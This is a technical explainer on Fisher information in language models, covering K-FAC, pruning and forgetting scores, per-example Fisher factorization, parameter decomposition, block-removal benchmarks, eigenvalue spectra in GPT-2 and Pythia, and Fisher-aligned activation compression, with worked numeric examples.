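F(x) has one row and one column for every weight. For SmolLM2-360M, a small language model with 360 million weights, that makes 1.3 × 10¹⁷ entries, which would fill about 520,000 terabytes at four bytes each, so nobody forms the full matrix. Researchers can score a single direction v without it, because vᵀF(x)v is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities change along v. But finding the most sensitive directions, or comparing the matrices of two prompts, requires a shorter description of F(x).

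### Linear layers and K-FAC

Most of a transformer's weights sit in linear layers, and there the gradient has a simple form. A linear layer multiplies its input activation a by a weight matrix M to produce the output s = Ma. The weight M_ij connects input j to output i, so raising it by ε raises s_i by εa_j and leaves the other outputs alone. If b is the gradient of log p(y) with respect to s, the chain rule gives

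∂ log p(y) / ∂M_ij = b_i a_j

The gradient for the whole layer is therefore baᵀ, the outer product of an output gradient and an input activation. (A text with several tokens contributes one such product per position, and the gradient is their sum.)

Consider the weight direction uvᵀ, which reads the input along v and writes to the output along u. Its squared sensitivity is the average of

(b · u)² (a · v)²

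A weight direction uvᵀ scores high only if the input activation has a component along v and changes along u affect the network's output. If either condition fails, the score is zero. At a single token position with input activation a, changing the weight matrix M by εV changes the layer's output by εVa. The score of V is therefore exactly (Va)ᵀG(Va), where G is the pullback Fisher matrix at the layer's output.

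*Kronecker-factored approximate curvature*, or K-FAC, treats the two factors as unrelated and replaces the average of their product with the product of their averages:

average of (b · u)² (a · v)² ≈ (uᵀC_b u)(vᵀC_a v)

C_a is the average of aaᵀ and C_b is the average of bbᵀ. K-FAC approximates the layer's full Fisher matrix by the Kronecker product C_a ⊗ C_b, which contains every product of an entry of C_a with an entry of C_b. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its Fisher matrix has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while C_a and C_b together have 33.6 million.

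This saving makes K-FAC less accurate, as an invented layer with two inputs and two outputs shows. The layer processes two prompts equally often. On the first, only input 1 is active and only output 1 affects the prediction; on the second, the same is true of input 2 and output 2. If every non-zero activation and gradient equals 1, the weight from input 1 to output 1 has a true score of ½. The weight from input 2 to output 1 has a true score of zero, because output 1 never matters when input 2 is active. K-FAC gives all four weights a score of ¼ because it measures how active each input is and how much each output matters, but not whether the two happen on the same prompt.

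The outer-product form also lets researchers compare Fisher matrices without building them. The dot product of two weight gradients baᵀ and b′a′ᵀ is (b · b′)(a · a′), so computing it requires only the short vectors. *The Geometry of Updates* uses a related identity to estimate the similarity between two tasks' Fisher matrices for the unembedding weights. The method makes one pass over the data, works with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and stores each task as a 16-kilobyte summary. The paper also shows that tasks with identical activations can have orthogonal updates to those weights, so comparing activations alone can miss the difference.

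### Scores for removing or protecting a weight

The simplest shortcut keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which gives each weight its average squared gradient. Other scores come from *pruning*, the removal of weights to make a network smaller. Setting a weight w to zero moves it by −w, and a second-order expansion estimates the resulting change in the loss:

change in loss ≈ −g w + ½ q w²

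Here g is the average gradient of the loss with respect to w, and q is its second derivative. The size of the first term is called *gradient times weight*, or the Taylor score. At the end of training the average gradient should be close to zero, which leaves the second term. *Optimal Brain Damage*, a pruning method that LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1990, uses this second term as its score. Many later methods replace q with the average squared gradient.

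The scores can rank the same two weights differently. In this made-up example, weight A has a value of 2 and loss gradients of 0.3 and −0.3 on two prompts. Weight B has a value of 0.1 and a loss gradient of 1 on both prompts.

| Score | Formula | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Fisher | average of g² | 0.09 | 1 |
| Gradient times weight | size of w × average g | 0 | 0.1 |
| Optimal Brain Damage, with squared gradients | ½ w² × average g² | 0.18 | 0.005 |

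The diagonal Fisher ranks B first because the output is more sensitive to B per unit of change. Optimal Brain Damage ranks A first because removing A changes its weight by twenty times as much as removing B does. Gradient times weight gives A a score of zero because its two gradients cancel. The diagonal Fisher also depends on the scale of the weights, just as activation sensitivity depends on the units of the activations. Multiplying it by w² removes that dependence.

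All three scores treat weights one at a time. *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, which Hassibi and Stork introduced a few years later, lets the remaining weights adjust when one disappears. If Q is the matrix of second derivatives (the *Hessian*), the cost of removing weight i is

w_i² / (2 [Q⁻¹]_ii)

Suppose two weights both equal 1, each has a second derivative of 2, and their mixed second derivative is 1.8, as might happen if their inputs nearly always agree. Optimal Brain Damage estimates that removing the first weight increases the loss by 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon raises the second weight to 1.9 to compensate and estimates an increase of 0.19. Removing both weights increases the loss by 3.8, almost twice the sum of their separate Optimal Brain Damage scores. The off-diagonal entries account for all of these differences, but using those entries requires inverting Q, which is as large as the Fisher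 matrix.

*Elastic weight consolidation*, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the diagonal Fisher to protect weights instead of removing them. When a network that has learned one task trains on another, the method adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) Σ_i F_ii (θ_i − θ_i*)²

The θ_i* are the weights after training on the first task, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Without the factor λ, the sum is ½ δᵀFδ with the off-diagonal entries of F set to zero, so it estimates how much the network's predictions on the first task have changed.

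Elastic weight consolidation now serves mainly as a baseline. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on two tasks in succession and measured how much perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose on the first task. In Mamba-790M, which replaces attention with a recurrent state, the median rise was 1.45-fold with elastic weight consolidation and 1.68-fold when they trained only the six layers that fine-tuning normally changes least. But in two transformers, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B, training only the six least-changed layers prevented forgetting better than elastic weight consolidation's Fisher penalty did.

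A fixed penalty doesn't account for changes in the Fisher matrix as the weights move. Muriithi, Thapar and Berndt (2026), in *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity*, found a related problem in small networks. They used derivatives to choose a weight direction that should rotate the function the network had learned. The function moved as predicted when they recomputed the direction at each step, but drifted away from the prediction when they kept following the original direction.

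Pruning scores remain in routine use because they take little computation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends gradients as a quick screen before computationally intensive interventions, which need more computation for each component tested. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) scores groups of weights by adding up their squared gradients. *GradMAP* (2026) does the same for whole layers. It also derives an upper bound on the damage from removing a layer, but the derivation uses a first-order approximation, so the result doesn't bound the real damage from a change that large. The last two papers use gradients of the loss on observed text, so their "Fisher" is the empirical Fisher.

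Another approach samples many weight settings near the trained one and averages the rise in loss, so it doesn't rely on curvature at a single point. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, applied this approach to the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) of two-layer transformers. In the second layer, heads with high scores tended to have memorised many token sequences, while heads that followed simple algorithms, such as matching brackets, scored low. The score therefore reflected the complexity of what a head had learned, which isn't the same as how much the model needs that head.

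### Factorizing per-example Fisher matrices

Averaging over prompts discards information that an interpretability researcher may want. If two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, their Fisher matrices should look alike. Matena and Raffel, in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, built a method on this idea, which they call NPEFF. It approximates each prompt's matrix as a weighted sum of shared parts:

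F(x_i) ≈ Σ_j c_ij h_j h_jᵀ, with every c_ij ≥ 0

Each h_j is a direction in weight space, and c_ij is the amount of component j used for prompt i. A prompt can involve several components. Earlier work clustered loss gradients instead, which assigns each prompt to exactly one group.

Matena and Raffel made the problem small enough to solve by multiplying the gradients by a random matrix, which shortened them from hundreds of millions of entries to about 16,000 or fewer while roughly preserving their dot products. They also rescaled every F(x) to the same overall size so that a few unusually sensitive prompts would not dominate the fit. The fitting procedure then alternated between updating the coefficients and updating the directions.

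They applied the method to SmolLM2-360M on four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting questions into 10 topics, sorting requests into 151 intents, and answering trivia. To see what a component represented, they looked at the prompts with the largest coefficients. One component's top prompts all asked how to lose weight quickly, and another's all asked in which year a famous person died. Human raters found a possible or definite common theme in 78% of the components for the topic task and 90% for trivia, compared with 3% and 1% for random groups of prompts.

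A second version of the method replaced the full Fisher matrix with the gradient of the most probable answer alone. With two possible answers, the versions gave similar results. With 10 topics, the model made the same prediction for all of a component's top 16 prompts in 95% of the gradient version's components, but in only 36% of the Fisher version's. The single gradient mostly captured what favoured the most probable answer. Matena and Raffel also counted components whose top prompts shared a correct label but not a prediction, which they took as evidence of an influence that other influences sometimes outweigh. On the intent task, these made up 20.5% of the Fisher version's components, 1.8% of the gradient version's, and none of those from gradient clustering.

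They then changed the model's weights along individual components. The directions h_j existed only in the shortened space, so they recovered approximate directions among the real weights with *compressed sensing*, which reconstructs a vector from few measurements by assuming most of its entries are zero. Moving the weights along a recovered direction changed the predictions on its top prompts far more than on random ones. The ratio of KL divergences averaged 16.5 for sentiment, 22.0 for topics, 12.5 for intents and 45.1 for trivia. The top prompts' Fisher matrices were slightly smaller than those of random prompts, so greater overall sensitivity doesn't explain the difference.

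Some of this selectivity follows from how the method chooses its directions. If the factorization is accurate, a small push along h_j must have its largest effects where c_ij is large. The experiment adds evidence that the recovery step worked and that the pattern holds for a push of finite size. It resembles steering more than ablation, because it doesn't remove a mechanism to see whether the behaviour disappears. The gradient version found fewer of the competing influences but produced slightly more selective changes on all four tasks (a ratio of 51.1 on trivia, for instance), so disrupting the winning answer is easier than finding everything that contributed to the prediction.

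### Grouping parts of the weights into mechanisms

*Parameter decomposition* splits weight matrices into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another, like uvᵀ above. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) assigns each piece a *causal importance* between 0 and 1 on each input. If the value is 0, removing any fraction of the piece, alone or with other unimportant pieces, does not change the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains these values against both random partial removals and removals chosen to change the output as much as possible.

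A mechanism may consist of several pieces, so a clustering step groups the pieces that belong together. It can group pieces that tend to be important on the same inputs, which is called *coactivation*, or pieces that have similar effects on the output, as measured by Fisher information. The evidence on which works better comes from a single informal report on the site of Goodfire, an interpretability company. In that report, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, coactivation recovered the known mechanisms and Fisher similarity did not, although Mayner had predicted that Fisher similarity would work better.

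The main test used 20 published decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms. Mayner changed only the similarity measure and compared the resulting groups with the correct ones using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Further tests used 27 decompositions with planted groups and a language model with 67 million weights. For the language model, Mayner measured how far the next-token distribution shifted when only some of the groups were active. The last column of the table gives the increase in this shift relative to coactivation.

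| Similarity measure | Match, published networks | Match, planted groups | Extra damage, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.0109 |
| Fisher similarity | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.0113 |
| Control without directions | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.0070 |

On the published networks, Fisher similarity did no better than a random shuffle, probably because it compares how the pieces affect the output but not when. In a further constructed test, Mayner gave pieces independent triggers but the same effect on the output, and Fisher similarity scored 0.48 lower than coactivation. K-FAC, which also accounts for the input side, did better on the published networks, reaching 0.80 in one family. The benchmark may also favour coactivation, because the correct groups in the multi-layer networks are pieces that serve the same input feature.

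Fisher similarity recovered some of the planted groups, but coactivation carried no information in those decompositions, so Fisher similarity didn't beat a working alternative. On the language model, even the control that ignored directions caused less damage than Fisher similarity or K-FAC. The methods differed more in behavioural tests. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the groups that coactivation selected lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2 nats, while removing K-FAC's groups lowered it by 1.8. Removing K-FAC's groups also disturbed unrelated text less, so they may simply have covered less of the model's computation.

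### Do the scores predict the damage from removing a block?

A pruning score should at least identify the parts a network can do without. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several scores in *Drop-Then-Recovery* using π₀.₅, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its language part has 18 transformer blocks. For each score, they deleted the lowest-ranked blocks, fine-tuned the remaining model for 30,000 steps, and measured how often the robot completed simulated tasks. The intact model succeeded 91.7% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

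| Score used to choose the blocks | 9 removed | 12 removed | 16 removed | 17 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times block output | 94.0% | 92.1% | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| Gradient times weight | 94.2% | 92.0% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Squared gradient | 94.2% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 88.7% |
| Squared gradient times squared weight | 91.8% | 90.6% | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| Trace of the Hessian | 91.3% | 90.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
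| Rise in loss when the block alone is missing | 89.6% | 88.4% | 87.2% | 88.7% |
| Total size of the weights | 88.0% | 88.0% | 81.9% | 83.8% |

Sun and colleagues devised the score in the first row. It multiplies the gradient at a block's output by what the block adds to the residual stream, which estimates the effect of removing that contribution. The formula doesn't include individual weights. The score ranked first or nearly first at every level of block removal. The other gradient scores all did better than weight magnitude, but their ranking changed with the number of blocks removed.

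Differences of about a point may be chance, and the last two columns contain less evidence than they appear to. With 17 blocks removed, only one remains. Five of the scores kept the first block, while gradient times weight kept the sixth and lost about four points. With 16 removed, the squared gradient kept the first and eighth blocks and reached 84.2%. The two leading scores kept the first and sixth and reached 92.2%, so the choice of one block accounts for the eight-point gap.

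These figures also measure whether a model can recover from a deletion, which differs from how much the deletion reduces performance at first. Fine-tuning can make up for a missing block that the original model relied on heavily, which may explain why the most direct measurement, the rise in loss when one block is missing, did worse than most of the gradient scores.

Abbes and colleagues bypassed one layer at a time in two transformers and two Mamba models and compared the immediate increase in loss with the layer's average squared gradient. The two rose together in all four models. In the transformers, though, the first layer accounts for about 62% of the total increase in loss, so a score that only singled out that layer would capture much of the pattern. Abbes and colleagues treat the result as supporting evidence only, because the diagonal Fisher ignores interactions between weights and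 depends on their scale.

They also found that a layer can be important by one measure but not by another. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion weights, removing early layers tended to do the most damage, while fine-tuning changed late layers most. In the two transformers where they measured the squared gradient, it was large in layers whose removal did a lot of damage and small in the layers that fine-tuning changed most. The squared gradient would therefore be a poor guide to where a transformer will store new information.

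How well gradient size predicts the effect of removing a component also depends on the task. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) ranked the 20 components of small transformers by gradient size and by the effect of removing them. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 for networks trained to reverse a sequence and 0.27 for networks trained to sort one. In one of the sorting networks it was −0.18, so removing components with larger gradients tended to have slightly less effect.

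Most weight-based scores for a block are sums over its individual weights, which assumes that the weights' separate effects add up. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) tested a similar assumption for neurons by ablating 50 groups of 100, both one neuron at a time and as whole groups. Removing a whole group hurt the model in 90% of cases, but the sum of the individual effects predicted an improvement for all 50 groups. Rankings from two halves of the data agreed well only for groups of about 100 neurons or more (a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.37 for groups of 30), so even direct ablation doesn't rank single neurons reliably enough to check a gradient score.

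## How many activation directions carry the sensitivity, and are they the high-variance ones?

In the language models measured so far, a small fraction of activation directions carries most of the sensitivity on any one prompt. But sensitivity declines smoothly from one direction to the next, so the number of "sensitive directions" depends heavily on how they are counted. The sensitive directions are also not necessarily the ones along which activations vary most.

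To count the directions that carry the sensitivity, researchers compute the mutually perpendicular unit eigenvectors of the pullback Fisher matrix G. The *eigenvalue* of an eigenvector v is vᵀGv, the sensitivity along v. The *spectrum* is the list of eigenvalues in descending order, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and their sum is the trace of G, or total sensitivity. If every direction affected the output equally, all the eigenvalues would be equal and G would be a multiple of the identity matrix.

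### Exact spectra in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has activations of only 768 entries, so Wang and colleagues could compute every eigenvalue of G. They did this for 100 contexts at each of four layers, using web text that they had selected for experiments on verb forms such as "run" and "runs". They summarised each spectrum by its *entropy effective rank*:

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ sₖ log sₖ), where sₖ = λₖ / Σⱼ λⱼ

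If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is m. A second count, the *participation rank*, also gives m in that case but puts less weight on small eigenvalues:

P = (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ²

Wang and colleagues also measured the distance from G to the nearest multiple of the identity, as a fraction of G's size. They proved that this fraction equals √(1 − P/d), where P is the participation rank and d is the number of activation entries. The participation ranks in the table come from this formula, and the other figures are medians.

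| Layer | Effective rank (middle half of contexts) | Participation rank | Deviation | Largest ÷ smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 (14–25) | about 6 | 0.996 | 95 million |
| 6 | 29 (21–42) | about 9 | 0.994 | 71 million |
| 9 | 117 (39–152) | about 33 | 0.978 | 50 million |
| 11 | 131 (52–154) | about 30 | 0.980 | 49 million |

The effective rank ranges from 2.4% of the 768 dimensions at layer 3 to 17% at layer 11. A deviation above 97% can make the sensitivity seem more concentrated than this, because the measure approaches 1 quickly. A matrix with equal sensitivity in 100 of the 768 directions and none in the others would deviate by 93%.

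The ratio in the last column is also a poor guide to the number of sensitive directions. It roughly doubles between layer 11 and layer 3, while the effective rank falls sevenfold. The ratio depends on the least sensitive direction, which contributes almost nothing to the total. Wang and colleagues found that the eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. Many directions therefore contribute almost nothing to small changes in the output, even though their sensitivity isn't exactly zero.

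Effective rank also differs between prompts. At layer 11, it varies threefold across the middle half of them. The trend across layers is clearer, and Picozzi also found that sensitivity is most uneven in the early and middle layers.

### A spectrum that falls as one over rank

Picozzi studied the output Fisher matrix H, which measures sensitivity at the final activation, in models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The 2nd through 80th eigenvalues fall roughly as one over rank, so the output is about half as sensitive to the 40th direction as to the 20th. These calculations used each prompt's 512 most probable tokens, which accounted for 90% of the probability on average. A calculation with the full vocabulary gave the same pattern.

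The pattern covers only part of the spectrum. A single power law was the preferred description of the whole spectrum for fewer than 7% of model-context combinations. In every combination, Picozzi detected a point where the eigenvalues began to decline at a different rate. Beyond that point, they typically fell as rank to the power −1.73.

Even so, an idealised spectrum that falls exactly as one over rank is useful for comparing ways of counting. For 768 directions with eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/768, the standard counts are as follows.

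| Way of counting | Number of directions |
|---|---|
| Total sensitivity ÷ largest eigenvalue | 7 |
| Eigenvalues at least a tenth of the largest | 10 |
| Directions needed for half the total | 21 |
| Participation rank | 32 |
| Eigenvalues at least a hundredth of the largest | 100 |
| Entropy effective rank | 152 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the total | 373 |

All seven answers describe the same matrix, so a paper that reports "7 sensitive directions" and one that reports "373" may differ only in how they count. We can compare their numbers only if both papers use the same definition.

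The idealised spectrum, whose eigenvalues decline as one over rank, has an effective rank of 152 and a participation rank of 32. GPT-2 Small's measured values at layer 11 are close to these, at 131 and about 30. A one-over-rank decline would therefore be enough to produce roughly the measured values, although the model's smallest eigenvalues are far smaller than 1/768 of its largest. At layer 3, the measured values are 18 and about 6, so the sensitivity is much more concentrated than in the idealised spectrum.

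### Why a few plausible tokens give a few sensitive directions

The output Fisher matrix H is the sum of p_a (w_a − w̄)(w_a − w̄)ᵀ over tokens, so each token adds sensitivity only along the offset w_a − w̄ between its unembedding row and the average row. These offsets average to zero when weighted by probability, so any one of them follows from the others. K possible tokens therefore give at most K − 1 sensitive directions (two for three tokens, for example), regardless of the activation's size. The same limit holds at every earlier layer, because the rank of JᵀHJ cannot exceed the rank of H.

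Softmax gives every token some probability, so a strict count of non-zero eigenvalues would include many directions that hardly matter. Picozzi uses a soft count, the *effective dimension*:

N(α) = Σₖ λₖ / (λₖ + α)

Here α is a chosen level of sensitivity. A direction whose eigenvalue equals α counts as half a direction, one with ten times that eigenvalue counts as 0.91, and one with a tenth of it counts as 0.09. Lowering α gives weaker directions more weight and raises the total.

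Computing N(α) normally requires the eigenvalues of H. Picozzi predicts it without them, by giving each token a weight

q_a = p_a ‖u_a − ū‖²

and using the sorted weights in place of the eigenvalues:

N(α) ≈ Σₖ q₍ₖ₎ / (q₍ₖ₎ + α), summed over the r largest weights

In this formula, u_a is the token's unembedding row in standardised coordinates, ū is the average of all such rows weighted by the current probabilities, and r is the number of independent directions the rows span. Picozzi standardises the coordinates by first subtracting the mean row, which removes changes that raise all logits equally, and then rescaling the activation space so that a step of length one in any direction changes the logit vector by the same length.

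In these standardised coordinates, H would be a multiple of the identity if all tokens were equally likely, so sensitivity would be the same in every direction. Any unevenness in the spectrum must therefore come from unequal token probabilities. Standardising also removes the dependence on activation units, which can reverse a ranking of directions in the model's original coordinates.

Suppose the four largest weights are 0.30, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.001, and the rest are negligible. With α = 0.03, the four terms are 0.91, 0.77, 0.50 and 0.03, which add up to about 2.2 directions. With α = 0.003, the total is about 3.1, and the fourth token contributes 0.25 of a direction, up from 0.03.

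The weights can approximate the eigenvalues because both lists have the same total, and because nearly perpendicular token offsets would make the two lists nearly equal. The approximation fails when token offsets lie along the same line. Picozzi gives the example of two equally likely tokens, which necessarily lie on opposite sides of the average. Each has a weight of ½, but both contribute to the same direction, so the true eigenvalues are 1 and 0. Using the weights would therefore suggest two weaker directions instead of one strong one.

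Such alignment is common in real vocabularies, where groups of similar tokens have similar unembedding rows. To measure it, Picozzi took the offsets of roughly the 64 highest-weighted tokens, scaled them to length one, and computed the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of their dot products. Perpendicular offsets would give 1, but the median was 14, so the guaranteed bounds on the approximation are loose. Even so, the eigenvalues being approximated stayed close to the weights. Between ranks 8 and 64, they were typically 0.69 to 1.13 times the corresponding weight. In artificial vocabularies where most offsets lay close to a few shared directions, these eigenvalues stopped following the weights, so the approximation depends on how the model's unembedding rows are arranged.

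### Testing the prediction

Picozzi settled the method's details on two model families, Pythia and GPT-2, before computing any exact spectra for the test set. The test set contained nine models from five other families, including the recurrent model RWKV and the state-space model Mamba, with 64 contexts for each model. Between ranks 8 and 32, the typical predicted eigenvalue was off by a factor of 1.15 to 1.23, depending on the family. The predicted effective dimension was off by 2.7% to 5.2% of its maximum possible value.

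The two baselines in this test were easy to beat. One assumed a flat spectrum with the correct total, and the other shuffled the order of the weights. For 14 models from seven families, Picozzi compared the full weights with weights based on probability alone, which ignore the distances between unembedding rows. This comparison is more informative because it separates the formula's two ingredients.

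In all seven families, the simpler version predicted the effective dimension more accurately, while the full version better predicted how quickly the eigenvalues decline. So the number of sensitive directions at the output depends mainly on how the model spreads its probability, and the arrangement of the unembedding rows helps determine those directions' relative strengths. This comparison mapped every model onto a shared list of 27,450 possible outcomes, so its errors aren't directly comparable with those from the models' full vocabularies.

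Picozzi also tested why the later eigenvalues fall faster by replacing parts of the model with artificial substitutes. The faster decline persisted when random unembedding rows replaced the real ones, but disappeared when the probabilities were also made to follow an exact power law. The small share of probability on low-ranked tokens is therefore enough to steepen the end of the spectrum, and the real unembedding steepens it further.

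However, "a few plausible tokens" describes these predictions only loosely. The 512 most probable tokens held less than 99% of the probability in every context, and the top 1,024 held less than 99% in 94% of contexts. A handful of likely tokens can explain why the first few directions are so sensitive, but the many unlikely tokens add a long series of weaker directions with no obvious cutoff.

### Why a steep spectrum need not have a natural cut-off

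Sensitive and insensitive directions can be cleanly separated only if the spectrum has a gap, where one eigenvalue is much larger than the next. A one-over-rank spectrum has no gap after the first few eigenvalues. The 20th is 5% larger than the 21st, and the 128th is 0.8% larger than the 129th, so a researcher who keeps 128 directions discards another that is almost as sensitive as the last one kept.

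Without a gap, the subspace is also hard to identify. Suppose a matrix has eigenvalues 10 and 1 along two axes. Adding an error of 0.05 to its off-diagonal entries turns the leading eigenvector by 0.3 degrees. If the eigenvalues are 1.01 and 1.00, the same error turns it by 42 degrees. The Davis–Kahan theorem shows that, in general, the possible rotation of a subspace grows with the size of the error divided by the gap.

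Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, measured this problem in the gradients of weight matrices. The study concerns GaLore, a training method that saves memory by keeping only the leading directions of each weight matrix's gradient, often 128, and recomputing them at intervals. Gur-Ari and colleagues had already reported in 2018 that the gradients of classification networks concentrate in a tiny subspace, and Thomas considers the leading part of the spectrum in language models consistent with their finding.

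In Pythia models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, between a few and about 20 directions accounted for half of the gradient's total squared size. A smooth one-over-rank spectrum would need a similar number, 21, so we can't conclude from this count alone that those directions form a separate group. The remaining singular values formed a long, smooth tail in which no step exceeded 3%. At the 128-direction cut-off, each value was about 0.5% larger than the next.

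To test whether the 128 directions were real properties of the model, Thomas split a batch of text in half and computed the leading directions from each half, keeping the weights fixed. The distance between the two subspaces was 73% of the maximum possible, compared with 74% for subspaces from the beginning and end of a refresh interval during training. Almost all of the subspace's apparent movement over time therefore came from differences between samples of text. On average, only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible.

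Averaging 64 gradients should shrink pure sampling noise by a factor of 8, but the tail shrank by a factor of only about 2.5 to 4. Thomas concludes that the tail is largely signal spread over many directions, so averaging does not remove it and reveal a gap. The same split-half test on ten pretrained language models gave distances between 67% and 83% of the maximum. Within the Pythia family, the reproducible core shrank from about 50 directions at 70 million parameters to about 21 at 6.9 billion.

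During training of the 1-billion-parameter model, the 128 directions always captured between 67% and 73% of the squared gradient, even though almost all of them changed at each refresh. The share of sensitivity that 128 directions capture can therefore be reproducible even when the directions themselves are not.

These were gradients of the loss with respect to the weights, computed with the labels that occur in the text, so their spectrum isn't the spectrum of G. An exact G for one prompt also has no sampling noise. But an average of G over prompts depends on which prompts the researcher chose, and if its spectrum has no gap, a different sample can give different directions near the cut-off. Split-half tests like Thomas's would show how many of those directions are stable.

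### Do high-variance directions carry the sensitivity?

The damage from discarding an activation direction depends on both the variance along it and the output's sensitivity to changes along it. But compression methods often keep the leading principal components, the directions of highest variance, on the assumption that they matter most.

Suppose we replace the activation's component along a direction with its average value. If the sensitivity is similar across prompts and the quadratic approximation holds, the average KL divergence is about half the variance times the sensitivity along that direction. Three invented directions show how ranking by this product differs from ranking by variance or sensitivity alone.

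| Direction | Variance | Sensitivity | Average KL divergence after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.005 nats |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 nats |
| C | 0.001 | 10 | 0.005 nats |

Principal component analysis would keep A and discard B, although removing B does 100 times as much damage as removing A. A ranking by sensitivity alone would keep C, although activations vary little along it and removing it does no more damage than removing A. The useful measure for compression combines variance and sensitivity.

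Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, tested a compression method that uses both. Their method, Fisher-Aligned Subspace Compression, looks for a projection P that minimises

average of (g · (x − Px))²

where x is the activation, Px is the part that survives compression, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x. The expression inside the brackets is the first-order change in the loss from discarding the rest of the activation. A direction with large variance costs little to discard if the gradient along it is close to zero.

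They compressed Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to half its rank and compared several methods on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), LAMA (completing factual statements) and BBH (multi-step reasoning). The baselines included ordinary variance-based compression, a version that multiplies each activation entry by its gradient before computing variances, and one that uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix.

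| Method | MMLU | LAMA | BBH | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 62.3% | 54.1% | 49.8% | 5.24 |
| Variance only | 51.5% | 42.8% | 41.2% | 6.12 |
| Diagonal Fisher | 53.2% | 45.1% | 42.0% | 5.95 |
| Gradient-weighted variance | 54.8% | 46.5% | 42.8% | 5.88 |
| Fisher-aligned | 57.8% | 50.4% | 45.5% | 5.65 |

Every method that used gradients did better than variance alone, with the largest advantage on facts. On a grammar test, variance-based compression scored 82.3% and the Fisher-aligned method 83.1%, compared with 84.5% for the original model. Shihab and colleagues infer that high-variance directions hold much of what the model needs for grammar, while many facts depend on directions with low variance and large gradients. The methods converged when they kept 80% of the rank, as one would expect if a subspace that large includes both kinds of direction.

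The gains were similar in four other models, including Gemma-2-9B and Mixtral-8x7B. On MMLU, the improvement over variance-based compression was 5.6 percentage points in three of them and 4.7 in the fourth. Such close agreement between different architectures is unusual, and the result needs independent replication.

The method also isolates sensitivity less cleanly than its objective suggests. Shihab and colleagues find the projection by solving an equation based on the covariance between activations and gradients. If the two were unrelated, this covariance would be zero and the equation would score every direction zero, but the original objective would still penalize discarding a direction with large activations and large gradients. The benchmark results are therefore evidence that gradient information improves on variance, but they don't establish that the method kept the most sensitive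 directions.

When they calibrated the method on false statements instead of ordinary text, the overlap between the chosen subspaces was below 60%, compared with above 85% between different samples of ordinary text. They interpret this change as a sign that the method finds directions that encode facts, but it could also result from the method's use of the empirical Fisher, whose gradients depend on the observed labels. Text to which the model assigns low probability will change those gradients whether or not the directions are related to factual knowledge.

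Picozzi compared activation size and sensitivity more directly, using features from a sparse autoencoder at the middle layer of Pythia-410M. Picozzi set one active feature to zero at a time, 303 times in all, and measured the exact KL divergence in the output. The predicted divergence ½ δᵀGδ, where δ is the change in the activation, had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence, compared with 0.896 for the size of the feature's activation alone.

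Activation size was therefore a much better guide here than the compression results might suggest. One difference is that Picozzi tested features active on the prompt, so each intervention removed something the model had represented at that moment. Variance across a large sample of text is less informative about any one prompt, and compression to half rank removes thousands of directions at once. Even when the correlation across features is high, there can be individual exceptions like direction B, which a compression method based on variance would wrongly discard.

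## What does a collapsed sensitivity subspace indicate?

In a *collapsed sensitivity subspace*, very few directions account for nearly all the measured sensitivity. This may mean that the model computes its answer in a few dimensions, but a confident prediction or a small sample can produce the same spectrum.

Either factor in G = JᵀHJ can cause the collapse. The output Fisher matrix H may have few large eigenvalues, or the Jacobian J may shrink most perturbations before they reach the output. The method used to estimate G may also have been unable to detect more directions than it did.

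### Limits set by the output

A model with K possible outcomes has at most K − 1 sensitive directions on any input, so a classifier that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" has at most one. A language model's vocabulary is too large for this limit to matter directly, but choosing prompts with only a few likely next tokens can have nearly the same effect. Wang and colleagues measured their *FishBack* spectra only at positions where the three most probable next tokens were all forms of the verbs under study and together had a probability of at least 0.7. They scanned between 44,000 and 166,000 text sequences per verb form to find a few hundred such positions.

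Three tokens define only two directions, so the spectrum at these positions tends to be concentrated regardless of what the middle layers do. The remaining probability adds many weaker directions, which is how GPT-2 Small could reach an effective rank of 131 at layer 11. Positions with twenty plausible continuations would probably give a higher effective rank.

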